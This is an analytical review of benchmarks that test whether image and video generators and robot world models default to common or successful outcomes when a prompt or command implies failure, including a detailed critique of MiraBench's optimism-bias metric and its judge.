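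By default, the four models in the main comparison drew passenger aircraft, wooden tables and perched birds. When the prompt asked for a military aircraft, a glass table or a flying bird, some could draw it. A model can therefore have a strong default and still follow a prompt for the uncommon version, as Seedream 5 Pro did with clocks.

To connect the defaults with training data, Teotia and colleagues used a version of one model trained on a single known dataset, CC12M. They scored the training images for the same attributes and compared them with the images the model generated from plain prompts. The correlation was 0.85, which is good evidence that features common in the training data are also common in the model's default output. There were exceptions. Flying birds, for example, were fairly common in the training images, but the model seldom drew them unless asked. The comparison also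 covers only plain prompts, so it doesn't show whether frequency overrides instructions.

Most of the models could not reliably follow a request for something "open" or "closed", although they drew both states by default. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew birds with closed wings from plain prompts but struggled when the prompt asked for closed wings. Another model had the same problem with full refrigerators. A lack of examples can't explain these failures, because the models drew the same states without being asked. The likelier cause is a weak link between the word and the appearance it describes. "Failed" could have the same weakness, since it also describes a state that looks different for every object.

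When Teotia and colleagues raised the guidance scale from 2 to 7.5 on one model, its score for drawing requested attributes rose from 0.261 to 0.315, but its score for variety under plain prompts fell from 0.839 to 0.802. The drop in variety matches the die rolls, where stronger guidance favored a few faces when the prompt didn't specify one. The gain in requested attributes suggests that guidance can help a model follow an instruction it has partly learned.

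### Training counts and instructions that reverse them

In the strictest version of the hypothesis, which *RADIANCE* (2026) calls "prior dominance", a familiar picture suppresses an unusual attribute that competes with it. For example, a model may fail to draw a dolphin with thorns even if it can draw dolphins and thorns separately. If so, a request should become harder for the model to follow as the competing picture becomes more common. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested this prediction on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training captions are public.

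The prompts were sentences whose subject and object can trade places, such as "a dog chasing a ball" and "a ball chasing a dog". A program counted how often each relation appeared in the captions. The image model then generated one image for each of 769 relations, and five people rated how well each image matched its prompt. The ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a statistical model related them to the counts.

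The model did better on relations that appeared more often in the captions. Among requests whose reversed version never appeared in the captions, ratings were 0.31 higher for every tenfold increase in how often the requested relation appeared. The model successfully drew 18 of the 26 relations that appeared more than 100 times.

The frequency of the reversed version mattered less than expected. Lovering and Pavlick looked at requests that never appeared in the captions but whose reversed versions appeared with varying frequency. Ratings were poor overall, but they changed by only an estimated −0.06 for every tenfold increase in the reversed version's frequency, which chance could easily have produced (*p* = 0.38). For requests that did appear, but less often than their reversed versions, the estimate was −0.11 and similarly uncertain. The effect was significant, at −0.40, only when the requested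 version was already the more common of the two. Competition should matter least there, so this pattern is hard to explain as a common version simply overriding a rare request.

The pictures suggest the same thing. Five of six sampled failures on rare relations showed only one of the two things in the prompt. A model that had reverted to the common relation would have drawn both, in their usual roles. In failures on frequent relations, the subject and object seemed to be doing something more common than the requested action, which looked more like that kind of reversion.

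Lovering and Pavlick found several well-matched images even for relations that appeared at most ten times in the captions. They suggest that the model may have generalized from similar relations, so many pictures of dogs biting bones might help it draw a hound chewing a stick. If video models generalize in the same way, counting the failed carton lifts in their training data would underestimate how much they have learned about failed lifts.

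The counts are rough because the program found a subject, verb and object in only about 10% of 1.3 billion captions, and in a hand-checked sample of 100 that it did parse, 36 should not have counted. The study is also observational, so whatever makes a relation common could affect the ratings in other ways. Even so, the study suggests that the absolute number of examples of the rare outcome matters more than how far the common outcome outnumbers it, a distinction that the phrase "success dominates the data" obscures.

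Later work has not filled this gap. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) finds that how often objects appear in CLIP's pretraining data predicts how well it handles new combinations of them, but the study tests matching images with captions, not generating images. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) notes that most experiments on data balance in image generators have been small, and that few studies trace failed combinations back to pretraining.

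### From unusual pictures to failed attempts

A failed attempt can look ordinary. The last frame of a failed carton lift shows a carton standing on a plate, which is a more common sight in photographs than a carton hanging in the air. A model that only favored common images might show the failure. A success prior has to be a learned expectation about sequences, such as that a hand will lift an object after closing on it. The image studies contain no sequences, so they can show that learned defaults sometimes persist despite instructions, but not that success is one of those defaults.

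The clustering test is also uninformative when there are only two outcomes. A model that can't interpret the word "failed", or can't draw a slipping carton, may produce a clean lift by default. Every readable error is a successful lift, so the errors cluster perfectly whatever their cause. Clocks avoid this problem because an incorrect clock could show any of hundreds of other times.

A video test could restore some of that variety by asking for specific failures. Suppose a researcher generates 100 clips for each of three prompts (the carton slips from the hand, the carton tips over, and the hand closes on empty air), and 60 clips for each prompt are wrong. If 55 of the 60 show a clean lift, the model is strongly biased toward success. If 20 show a clean lift and the other 40 show one of the other failures, the model often produces a failure, but not the one requested. Current image generators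 can differ in a similar way. MAI Image 2.5 drew only 10:10, while Ideogram 4.5 got the time wrong in many ways.

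## Video generators given two prompts that should end differently

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video generators change the ending of a scene when the cause of an event changes. It uses 319 pairs of prompts about cars and robot arms. The two prompts in a pair describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard. Neither prompt states the ending, so any failure is an implied failure.

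### How the pairs work

Each pair starts from a frame of a real recording, taken just before the action begins. The driving frames come from the nuScenes dataset and the robot frames from DROID. Both prompts describe the same camera and starting scene in the same words, and differ only in how they describe the action. Three researchers had to approve every pair, and they rejected about 37% of the first drafts.

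Some pairs change the surroundings instead of the movement. If a prompt mentioned ice and the road in the frame was dry, the researchers edited the picture to match, so those pairs may differ in more than the text.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that judged the die rolls in *CaliBench*, compares the two videos on four points:

- **Adherence:** the actions in the two videos visibly differ in the way the prompts describe.
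- **Physics:** the videos match until the action begins, then diverge as physics predicts.
- **Environment:** the background, the camera and the other objects are the same in both.
- **Outcome:** the final states differ in the expected direction.

The judge also applies the first three checks to each video separately. People labelled 421 samples, and the judge agreed with them 82.3% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (84.0%).

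The headline score is the average of the four paired pass rates, so a model that generated identical videos for both prompts would still score 25%. It would pass the environment check every time and fail the other three. The outcome score alone is more informative here.

### Results for nine models

| Model | Average of single-video checks | Average of paired checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
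| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2 (5B) | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

No model scored above 52% on the paired checks. The four open-source models (Cosmos-Predict2, Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX) averaged 27.8%, barely above the 25% a model would get by generating the same video for both prompts. Their outcome scores were all below 18%. If a pair has two possible endings, choosing one at random for each video would get both right a quarter of the time, so these models did worse than random choice would on such pairs. The result for any single pair could be chance, because each model generated only one video per prompt, unlike in the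 benchmarks that sample the same prompt many times.

Some physical changes affected the videos much more than others.

| What changes | Example | Outcome score, average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Force or degree | Gentle or hard braking | 40.4% |
| Position | Gripper closes on the object or beside it | 30.9% |
| Material or medium | Wooden block or sponge | 23.9% |
| Obstacles and object mass | Clear road or a traffic cone | 15.5% |
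| Timing | Gripper closes before or after reaching the object | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | Dry road or ice | 14.2% |

Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to changes that have obvious visual effects but miss those that depend on hidden properties. In one pair of prompts about friction, the model drew snow on the road, but the car stopped in about the same distance as on dry asphalt. Object mass, which an image cannot show, scored lowest of all the subcategories, at 7.4%.

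Visibility doesn't explain the whole ranking. The high score for force depends heavily on pairs about how hard a car accelerates, which averaged 75.4%. Pairs about how hard a robot pushes or pulls averaged only about 24%. Changes to the road layout also averaged about 24%, even though a cone is easy to see. Accelerating cars are common in web video, so familiarity may matter as much as visibility. Sensitivity also varied within a single model. Grok Imagine passed 83% of the pairs that contrasted driving at a steady speed with accelerating towards the car in front, but none that contrasted a steady speed with braking.

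### Where the pairs go wrong

Cai and colleagues stress the gap between the single-video and paired scores, because two convincing videos can fail to differ as they should. Their other figures suggest that most failures start earlier, when a model doesn't carry out the action it was given. Both videos passed every single-video check in 314 of the 2,871 pairs, and 91.7% of those 314 had the correct difference in outcome, though they were probably the easier pairs.

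The judge's written comments support the same conclusion. Among the 2,159 pairs that failed on outcome, both videos reached the same final state in 59.4%, an earlier fault, such as an action that never happened, prevented a meaningful outcome in 50.3%, and the outcomes differed in the wrong direction in 9.8%. These groups overlap. Earlier faults were the main problem when the prompts changed the action. When the prompts changed the surroundings, the usual problem was that the action went ahead unaffected by the change.

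This matters for the success-prior hypothesis because the failed grasps in *What-If World* come from changes to the action. In one pair of prompts, a robot gripper starts above a marker pen. In the first prompt, the gripper is lowered onto the marker and then closes, so it should grasp it. In the second, the gripper closes before it touches the marker, so it should miss. The model showed the robot picking up the marker both times.

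In the second video, the model overrides an implied failure, and Cai and colleagues think it has learned that an object near a gripper gets picked up. But there are two ways to get this result. If the fingers close in mid-air and the marker rises anyway, the model has the physics wrong. If the fingers close only once they reach the marker, the lift is physically correct but follows from a different action from the one in the prompt. In that case, the model may have no bias toward success and may just be bad at following instructions about timing.

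Another pair showed the opposite error. The robot should have lifted a dark cap in the first video and missed it in the second, but it failed to lift the cap in both. Cai and colleagues don't report how often models defaulted to each ending. Their outcome score can't show this either, because it detects when a model ignores the change in prompt but doesn't measure whether the model favors success.

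The existing videos could answer the question. Forty-four of the prompt pairs differ in where or when a gripper closes, which gives 396 pairs of videos across the nine models. On average, models got the outcome right in about 28% of the position pairs and 22% of the timing pairs. A researcher could count how many of the remaining pairs show the robot picking up the object in both videos and how many show it in neither. If the models have a success prior, pickups in both videos should be much more common than pickups in neither.

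### Small changes that flip the outcome

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator to find settings where a small change reverses the result. In one scene, a book slides into a can. A fast book tips the can onto a shelf, and a slower one leaves it on the table. The benchmark has 51 such pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it gets both endings right.

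Ten image-to-video models did poorly on these pairs, even when the prompts described the expected events. With the more detailed of two such prompt styles, the best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, got both endings right in 42.1% of the pairs the judge could assess. No other model exceeded 21% with that style.

A model called PhysRVG got none of the pairs right, but its accuracy on single videos near the tipping points was exactly 50%. That score gives equal weight to the two possible outcomes, so a model that always shows the same outcome gets 50%. Objects in PhysRVG's videos also moved only about 1% of the distance they should have.

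Objects often barely moved in the other models' videos too. In six of the ten models, they moved at most 11% of the correct distance on average. One of the six, at 6%, was the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, which generated the milk-carton clip. This result is evidence against the idea that a general bias toward movement explains that clip, although simulated books and cans are very different from a robot in front of a table. It is also evidence against a general bias toward success, because a model that usually errs by showing no movement should often leave the object on the table when prompted to show a lift.

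The models were also insensitive to numbers in the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculated gravity from the motion in each video and compared it with the value given in the prompt. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct simulations. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error of the ten models, yet when asked for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², it generated a fall that matched 11.8 m/s². Earth's gravity is 9.8 m/s², so in this case the model did produce something close to the familiar outcome.

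Trouble interpreting the text could partly explain these results. *GeoFlip Preview* (2026) avoids that problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing the first frame, for example by moving an object so that it should tip over instead of staying upright. It tested 16 models on 482 pairs of scenes. On the conditions that all the models completed, the best model showed the correct event only 28% of the time. A model can therefore miss the cause of a failure even when that cause is visible in the frame, so insensitivity is not only a problem with language.

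### Prompts for impossible events

Unlike these tests, *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts that directly contradict experience. These "anti-physics" prompts describe events that never happen. The study tested 12 text-to-video models, and human raters checked whether each video showed the right objects and event and met every physical requirement for its prompt.

Each model received about 100 anti-physics prompts and passed between 0% and 4.2% of them, so the best model passed roughly four. The models also failed most of the ordinary prompts, passing 8% to 31% of those on basic physics, such as objects moving in a straight line.

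Gu and colleagues report that models often failed by showing a more "reasonable" event instead of attempting the strange one, but they don't say how often. In their example, a model prompted for a glass of wine with reversed gravity generated a motionless glass. That is how wine normally behaves, but a model that rarely made anything move would also generate it.

In another test, Gu and colleagues wrote 20 pairs of prompts, with a sudden change such as a collision or breakage in one and a softened version in the other. The models got the visual change right in 22.1% of the sudden cases and 42.1% of the softened ones. In one video, a glass fell off a table and landed intact, when it would ordinarily break. Gu and colleagues think that models are biased toward smooth, continuous motion. The unbroken glass also seems to fit a success prior, because the accident does no damage. A sudden event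 that counts as a success, such as a nutcracker breaking a nut, would help separate the two explanations.

In *Impossible Videos*, Bai, Ci and Shou (2025) found that models followed such prompts more often. They gave ten models 260 prompts, and human annotators judged whether each video showed the impossible event. The open model Mochi 1 had the highest success rate, at 50.8%, and LTX had the lowest, at 16.5%. OpenAI's Sora showed the event in only 26.0% of its videos, although 98.4% of its videos had good visual quality.

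One of their prompts comes close to stating a failure, with someone pouring milk into a half-full glass but the amount of milk not changing. Many of the failed videos showed the right people and objects but obeyed real-world rules. As in *PhyWorldBench*, there is no count of the videos that failed this way.

CogVideoX-1.5 passed none of the anti-physics prompts in *PhyWorldBench* but followed 29% of the physical-law prompts in *Impossible Videos*. Results depend heavily on the scoring rules and the choice of prompts, so neither figure is a general measure of how often the common outcome overrides an instruction.

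The frequency claim doesn't fully explain the range in *Impossible Videos*, where the best model followed three times as many prompts as the worst. Apart from animation and special effects, no training set contains milk that disappears as someone pours it, so such events should be extremely rare for every model. Something besides rarity, perhaps the captions or the way the text enters the network, must account for much of the difference.

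A failed lift is also much less strange than reversed gravity, because it is unusual in robot data but breaks no law of physics. Some benchmark prompts also describe events that are odd but physically possible. *BRITE* (2026), a newer set of implausible prompts, includes a wedding where everyone wears gym clothes as well as a feather that falls faster than a bowling ball. Bai and colleagues have a category for social conventions, with prompts such as a programmer who starts eating a keyboard. All ten models followed the social prompts more often than those about physical laws. Sora followed 30.4% of the social prompts and 15.3% of the physical ones. The social category has only about 25 prompts, some of them about magic, but the result suggests that tests with impossible physics overstate how hard it is to get a model to show an ordinary failure.

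Better physics in video generators hasn't brought much improvement on prompts that ask for impossible events. *PhyEvolve* (2026) reports that LTX-Video-2.5 passed 19.4% of the basic physics prompts in *PhyWorldBench*, up from 8.0% for the original LTX-Video, but only 1.0% of the anti-physics prompts, up from zero. In *T2VPhysBench* (2025), Kling scored 0.38 on one group of physical laws and 0.00 when the prompts asked it to break them.

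### Does stating the outcome help?

In *What-If World*, Cai and colleagues added the expected ending to the prompts for Grok Imagine, with phrases such as "causing the gap between the ego car and the leading vehicle to increase" (the ego car is the one carrying the camera). The outcome score rose from 45.1% to 52.0%, but the new score covers 17 categories and the original covers 18. If Grok Imagine had failed the missing category completely, leaving it out would by itself raise the original score by about 3 points, so the true gain may be closer to 4 points than 7.

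The gain in *PhysResponse* was larger. The ten models got both endings right in 0% to 12.0% of the 51 pairs when the prompts didn't describe the outcomes. With the outcomes described, the range was 0% to 30.7% for one style of prompt and 0% to 42.1% for a more detailed style. But the prompts without outcomes also used a fixed template with a list of numbers attached, while the others were natural descriptions, so clearer writing could explain some of the improvement.

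*PhyWorldBench* has a partial control for this. Each event has a short prompt, a version that adds its physical consequences, and a version that adds scenery and other detail. For the seven open models, adding the consequences raised the pass rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Adding detail raised it by 1.3, so perhaps half the benefit came from the fuller prompt. But most of these consequences were ordinary ones that a model would tend to show anyway.

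*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with chains of events where one object sets off the next. Fuller descriptions of what should happen helped models include the right events, but the motion was still often physically wrong.

Cai and colleagues conclude from Grok Imagine's small improvement that the model often can't depict the right ending even when the prompt states it. But a model that can depict that ending could produce the same result if it strongly defaults to a different one. Running the failed prompts with many seeds, as suggested for the milk-carton clip, would help distinguish between these explanations.

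## MiraBench: failure prompts and failing robot actions

*What-If World* shows that video generators often give two different actions the same ending, but it doesn't show whether that ending is usually a success. MiraBench, where Yang and colleagues published the milk-carton clip, includes a test designed to detect a preference for success. It covers models that take robot commands as well as models that take text. Yang and colleagues conclude that optimism bias is pervasive in current systems, but their test supports a narrower conclusion because it measures whether two videos look different, not whether either shows a success.

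### How the test works

MiraBench has three levels. The first checks physical consistency, and the second checks whether the robot completes ordinary tasks. The third tests for optimism in five steps:

1. The researchers take a recording of a robot completing a task, such as moving an apple from a table to a crate, along with the robot's commands.
2. The world model receives the first frame and the original commands, and generates a *baseline* video.
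3. A program changes the commands in a way that should make the task fail.
4. The world model receives the same first frame with the changed commands, and generates a second video.
5. A vision-language model compares the two videos. If they look different, the world model has "preserved" the failure. If they look the same, it counts as biased.

At each time step, 29 numbers control the joints of the robot's arms, hands and waist. One change, *premature release*, almost cancels the left-hand commands while the robot is carrying the object:

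*a*′ₜ = 0.02 × *a*ₜ, for 0.40*T* ≤ *t* ≤ 0.80*T*.

Here *a*ₜ is the set of left-hand commands at step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps in the sequence. Another change, *weak grip*, halves the same commands from the 40% point onwards:

*a*′ₜ = (1 − *s*) × *a*ₜ, for *t* ≥ 0.40*T*, with the severity *s* set to 0.5.

Text-conditioned models can't take these numbers, so they get one of Gemini-2.5-Pro's failure prompts for each change instead.

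| Change | What happens to the commands | What the text prompt describes | Outcome according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Left-hand commands halved | A pick-up attempt with 0.1 newton of force | Failure implied |
| Premature release | Left-hand commands cut to 2% during the carry | The robot lets go before reaching the destination | Failure stated |
| Carry slip | Left-hand commands run early by a quarter of the sequence | The object slips in the robot's grasp | Open |
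| Contact oscillation | Both arms shake during contact | The fingers tremble before an attempt to lift | Open |
| Wrist tilt | Both wrists turn by 0.8 radians (46 degrees) | An awkward grasp, then a move to place the object in the crate | Success |
| Approach overshoot | Left-arm commands enlarged by 30% | The hand goes too far, then corrects itself to grasp the object | Successful grasp |

The nine tasks include folding cloth, pouring, and moving fruit and vegetables. Each task gets the weak grip, the premature release and one of the other four changes.

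The judge is InternVL3-78B, the same model that scored the carton clip. It compares the baseline and changed videos at seven moments between 81% and 97% of the way through, when a dropped object should already be on the table. At each moment, it is given the baseline frame on the left and the changed frame on the right, and it labels the object's location and state "same" or "different". The majority label is the result for that pair of videos. The final score, *failure preservation*, is the percentage of pairs labeled "different".

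### Scores for the 12 configurations

Four of the 12 configurations are versions of DreamDojo, from Nvidia and several universities. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) present it in *DreamDojo* as a general robot world model built from large-scale videos of people. Models with "GR1" in their names had extra training on recordings of the GR1 humanoid robot. The table also includes each model's completion rate on ordinary tasks, from the benchmark's second level.

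| Model | Steered by | Ordinary tasks completed | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76% | 30.8% |
| Wan2.1 14B | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
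| Wan2.2 5B | Text | 92% | 56.4% |
| HappyHorse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| WanX | Text | 70% | 46.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

The action-conditioned models average 22% and the text-conditioned ones 52%. Yang and colleagues also conclude that models that do well on ordinary tasks don't necessarily preserve failures, that larger models are no better at preserving them, and that extra training on successful recordings makes models worse at it.

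The samples behind these percentages are small. Eleven of the 12 scores match multiples of 1/39 after rounding (48.7% is 19 out of 39, and 12.8% is 5 out of 39), and the other fits 7 out of 40. The benchmark's settings specify two recordings of each task and three changes to each recording, which would make 54 comparisons, whereas 39 would be 13 recordings with three changes each. The three comparisons from each recording also share a baseline video, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6% to 27% for a score of 12.8% and 34% to 64% for a score of 48.7%.

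### Two videos can match without showing a success

For failure preservation, the judge bases its verdict on both videos and never decides whether a video shows a success. The metric is therefore not the opposite of the optimism rate, though it sounds like it.

| Baseline video | Video with the changed action | Likely verdict | How MiraBench counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Same | Biased |
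| Success | Failure | Different | Failure preserved |
| Failure | The same failure | Same | Biased |
| Failure | Another kind of failure | Different | Failure preserved |
| Failure | Success | Different | Failure preserved |

The first two rows work as intended. In the third, the model is marked as biased towards success even though it didn't show a success. In the last, the model shows a success where it should show a failure, and gets credit for it.

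These rows matter for the original DreamDojo models, which completed only 14% and 18% of ordinary tasks. If the smaller model's baseline videos in the failure test succeeded equally rarely, at most 14 of its 48.7 percentage points could come from successes that turned into failures. The rest would come from cases where the baseline video already showed a failure. The larger model's low score has a similar problem, because MiraBench counts matching videos as optimism even when the robot accomplishes nothing in either.

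Human annotators saw this kind of failure often. They watched 210 DreamDojo-14B videos of ordinary tasks and judged that the robot completed the task in 30.5% of them, including only 2 of 100 in a set of simple pick-and-place tasks. Most often, in 66% of the failed clips, the robot failed because it did nothing useful and jittered in place.

The versions trained on GR1 recordings are easier to interpret, because they complete 92% of ordinary tasks. DreamDojo-GR1 14B got "same" in 87% of comparisons. If 92% of its baselines succeeded, then at least 79% of the comparisons had a successful baseline and a matching second video. But the 92% comes from scenes like those in the extra training. MiraBench reports that the DreamDojo-GR1 models' completion rate dropped to about 7% on unfamiliar scenes, and at least some of the nine failure tasks may involve such scenes.

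The judge is instructed to answer "different" if the object is "dropped/missing/wrong place". An object that vanishes because of a rendering error therefore counts as a preserved failure, so a model can gain points by generating objects badly.

### Would the changed actions really fail?

Yang and colleagues say failure is guaranteed because each change "necessarily prevents task completion" under correct physics. They inferred this from the design of the changes and did not execute the changed commands. Annotators checked the text prompts against the original recordings, but those recordings show the robot succeeding.

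The guarantee may not hold, because weak grip, premature release, carry slip and approach overshoot affect only the robot's left side, so they cause a failure only if the robot is using its left hand. The hand commands also set joint positions, not forces, so halving them doesn't necessarily halve the grip. If the commands are on a scale from −1 to 1, as the benchmark's description suggests, multiplying them by 0.02 moves each finger joint close to the middle of its range. This leaves the hand half closed, and whether it drops an apple then depends on the apple's size.

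Xu and colleagues later tested the same six kinds of change on a different simulated robot, and 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded. MiraBench uses a severity of 0.5. In these tests, 14% of attempts failed at a severity of 0.4 and 37% at 0.6. Across all severities, half of the attempts with premature release failed, although it sounds like the change most certain to cause failure.

If MiraBench's robot behaved similarly, a perfect world model would correctly show many successes and score somewhere between 14% and 37%, so 100% may be the wrong target. Five of the six action-conditioned scores are between 12.8% and 23.1%. These low scores could come from models that ignore their commands or from models that respond to them fairly accurately. The 14% to 37% range is only a rough guide, because the two robots have different hands and their severity scales may not match.

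### Some failure prompts describe a success

The text prompts raise the opposite problem, because a model can follow the prompt exactly and still count as biased. The wrist-tilt prompt for the apple task has the robot grasp the apple awkwardly before moving it "to place it into the bottom shelf". A correct video could end with the apple in the crate, as in the baseline. The overshoot prompt describes a hand that corrects its position and grasps the object, which makes a normal ending more likely than a failure. Four of the 27 combinations of task and change use one of these two prompts, and another five use the carry-slip or oscillation prompts, which leave the outcome open.

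HappyHorse's results by type of change fit this explanation. Human annotators found bias in all of its wrist-tilt and overshoot clips but in only 40% of its premature-release clips, where the prompt clearly states the failure. Wan2.1's results don't fit, since annotators found no bias in its wrist-tilt clips. There were probably only about two clips of each of the rarer types per model, so neither model's results are strong evidence.

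The weak-grip prompt could inflate scores instead. The baseline prompt says that the apple goes into the crate, but the weak-grip prompt mentions only an attempt to pick it up from the table. If a model ignores the "0.1 newton" and shows the robot lifting the apple easily, the video could end with the apple in the robot's hand rather than in the crate. The judge would then answer "different", and a clear override would count as a preserved failure. Because every task includes this prompt, the error could affect up to a third of the comparisons for text-conditioned models.

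The two versions of this change also differ in strength. Yang and colleagues treat a grip of 0.1 newton as equivalent to halving the hand commands, but half of a firm grip might still hold an apple, while 0.1 newton certainly would not. The test is therefore different for text-conditioned and action-conditioned models, even when the change has the same name.

### How well the judge agrees with people

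Excluding borderline cases, the judge matched human labels on 87.8% of 294 clips. Its reported error rates imply that people had labeled about 217 of those clips, or 74%, as biased, so a judge that labeled every clip biased would have been right 74% of the time. This judge recognized 87% of the biased clips and 90% of the unbiased ones.

Most of those clips came from DreamDojo models, so the average says little about text-conditioned ones.

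| Model in the validation test | Biased clips recognized | Unbiased clips recognized |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-14B | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| DreamDojo-2B | 78.3% | 100% |
| HappyHorse | 33.3% | 100% |
| Wan2.1 | (no biased clips) | 100% |

For HappyHorse, the judge missed two thirds of the bias that people saw. Based on the percentages, there were three biased clips for every five unbiased ones. Annotators labeled 29 HappyHorse clips, so probably at most nine were biased, and the judge found three of them. The validation has no other biased clips from text-conditioned models, so nobody has shown that the judge can recognize bias in Wan2.1, Wan2.2, WanX or Kling.

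The judge's error rates on the validation clips can't be used to correct its benchmark scores, because the two are inconsistent. A judge that recognizes 33.3% of biased clips and raises no false alarms would call at most 33.3% of comparisons biased, even if the model ignored every failure prompt. In the benchmark, the judge called 43.6% of HappyHorse's comparisons biased. So the validation clips must differ from the benchmark clips in some way, or there were too few of them to give reliable error rates.

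The judge also used two sets of instructions. The more lenient set, used for text-conditioned models whose videos look unlike the robot recordings, tells the judge to answer "different" only if the action is fundamentally different. This should produce more "same" answers and lower failure-preservation scores. Yang and colleagues say HappyHorse and the Wan models need the lenient set, but their validation table lists Wan2.1 with the standard one.

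Seven votes may also come from fewer than seven separate observations. The action-conditioned models generate 13 frames at a time, and in a clip that short, the seven sampling points fall on about three different frames. If the 13-frame cut-off that complicates the carton clip's scores also applied here, the judge saw only the first sixth of each Wan video, before the robot would normally have had time to carry anything.

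An earlier version of the judge seems to have performed much worse. *Optimism Bias World Model Benchmark* (2026), a dataset page for what appear to be the same 420 human annotations, reports a best AUC of 0.598, from InternVL3-78B, where guessing would give 0.5. That version received whole videos and hints about the change. Comparing single late frames may well work better. But the page lists only 286 clips with clear labels, about as many as the 294 in the final validation. If the researchers used those same clips to choose the frames and wording, 87.8% overstates the judge's accuracy on new ones.

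Khose, Zhang and colleagues also had trouble with such judges. In *WFM-Eval*, they found that no single vision-language model reliably predicted task completion in robot videos. Different judges erred in opposite directions, and combining them did not cancel the errors, so they scored task completion, invented objects and consistency over time separately.

### What people saw in the videos

The human labels are better evidence than the automatic scores because they measure insensitivity and success separately. Annotators answered one question about whether the changed video responded enough to the change and another about whether it still showed the task succeeding. A pilot study covered 88 clips from three models.

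| Model | Clips | Too little response to the change | Task still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B, trained on GR1 | 30 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| HappyHorse | 29 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| Wan2.1 | 29 | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The two columns show that a clip can be insensitive without being optimistic. Annotators found too little response in 25 of the 30 DreamDojo clips but a success in only 18, so this was true of at least seven clips. The automatic test would tend to count such clips as optimism.

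The first column is also inconsistent. The pilot study gives two bias rates for HappyHorse, 62.1% and 35.7%, one in its text and the other in its table. They might differ because the 62.1% includes clips that annotators marked as mildly biased. Yang and colleagues state that the three percentages in this column match their main results exactly, but the main results imply 77%, 44% and 13%.

Wan2.1's 3.4%, or one clip in 29, is harder to reconcile with the rest of the data. A breakdown by type of change gives Wan2.1 bias rates of 20% for weak grip, 30% for premature release, and 50% each for overshoot and oscillation. If the clips were spread across the types as the benchmark prescribes, those rates would give about nine clips, or 31%. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for the other two models. Perhaps the 3.4% leaves out borderline clips while the other two percentages include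 them, which would make Wan2.1 look much more responsive by comparison.

Despite these problems, the labels support two findings. The first is that at least one action-conditioned model barely responds to hand commands. Annotators found bias in every DreamDojo-2B clip with a weak grip or a premature release, probably about 20 clips. Some of those attempts might really have succeeded, but probably not all of them. The same model showed no bias in its few wrist-tilt clips. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble detecting changes in grip because the arm's path stays the same. A model could learn to move the arm correctly while making little use of the finger commands, especially if the fingers nearly always close at the same point in training.

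Second, HappyHorse sometimes overrides a failure described in its prompt. It responded too little in about four of ten premature-release clips, although the prompt says that the robot lets go before reaching its destination. In other clips it responded correctly. In one example, the changed video clearly showed the task failing, and annotators found no bias. The model can therefore depict some failures but sometimes doesn't when it should, as the success-prior hypothesis predicts. The same pattern would appear if the model correctly interpreted only some descriptions of failure.

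In one DreamDojo example, objects in the baseline video pass through each other and deform impossibly, but the robot mostly completes the task in both videos. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't depend on a good understanding of physics. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can generate the usual outcome without believable steps leading to it.

### Larger models and extra training

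The comparison by size depends on one large difference. DreamDojo's score falls from 48.7% (19 comparisons) for the 2-billion-parameter version to 12.8% (5 comparisons) for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (*p* ≈ 0.001 if the comparisons were independent). For the versions trained on GR1, the score drops from 9 comparisons to 5, which chance could easily produce. The two action-conditioned Cosmos models differ by about 1 comparison.

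The large difference is also the hardest to interpret, because both of the original DreamDojo models fail most ordinary tasks. The larger one may have a stronger success prior, or it may just generate more stable videos, so that two failed attempts look more alike. It does keep objects more consistent than the smaller model, scoring 38.7 against 21.3 on MiraBench's measure. The result is evidence against the idea that size alone makes models respond more to their commands, but it isn't evidence that size makes them more optimistic.

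Correcting for the judge's errors would remove the small difference between the two GR1-trained versions. The judge labeled 77% of the smaller model's comparisons and 87% of the larger model's as biased, but it misses more bias in the smaller model and has a higher false-alarm rate on the larger one. Adjusting for the error rates from the validation test brings both bias rates to about 98%. This correction is rough because the smaller model's false-alarm rate is based on only about four clips.

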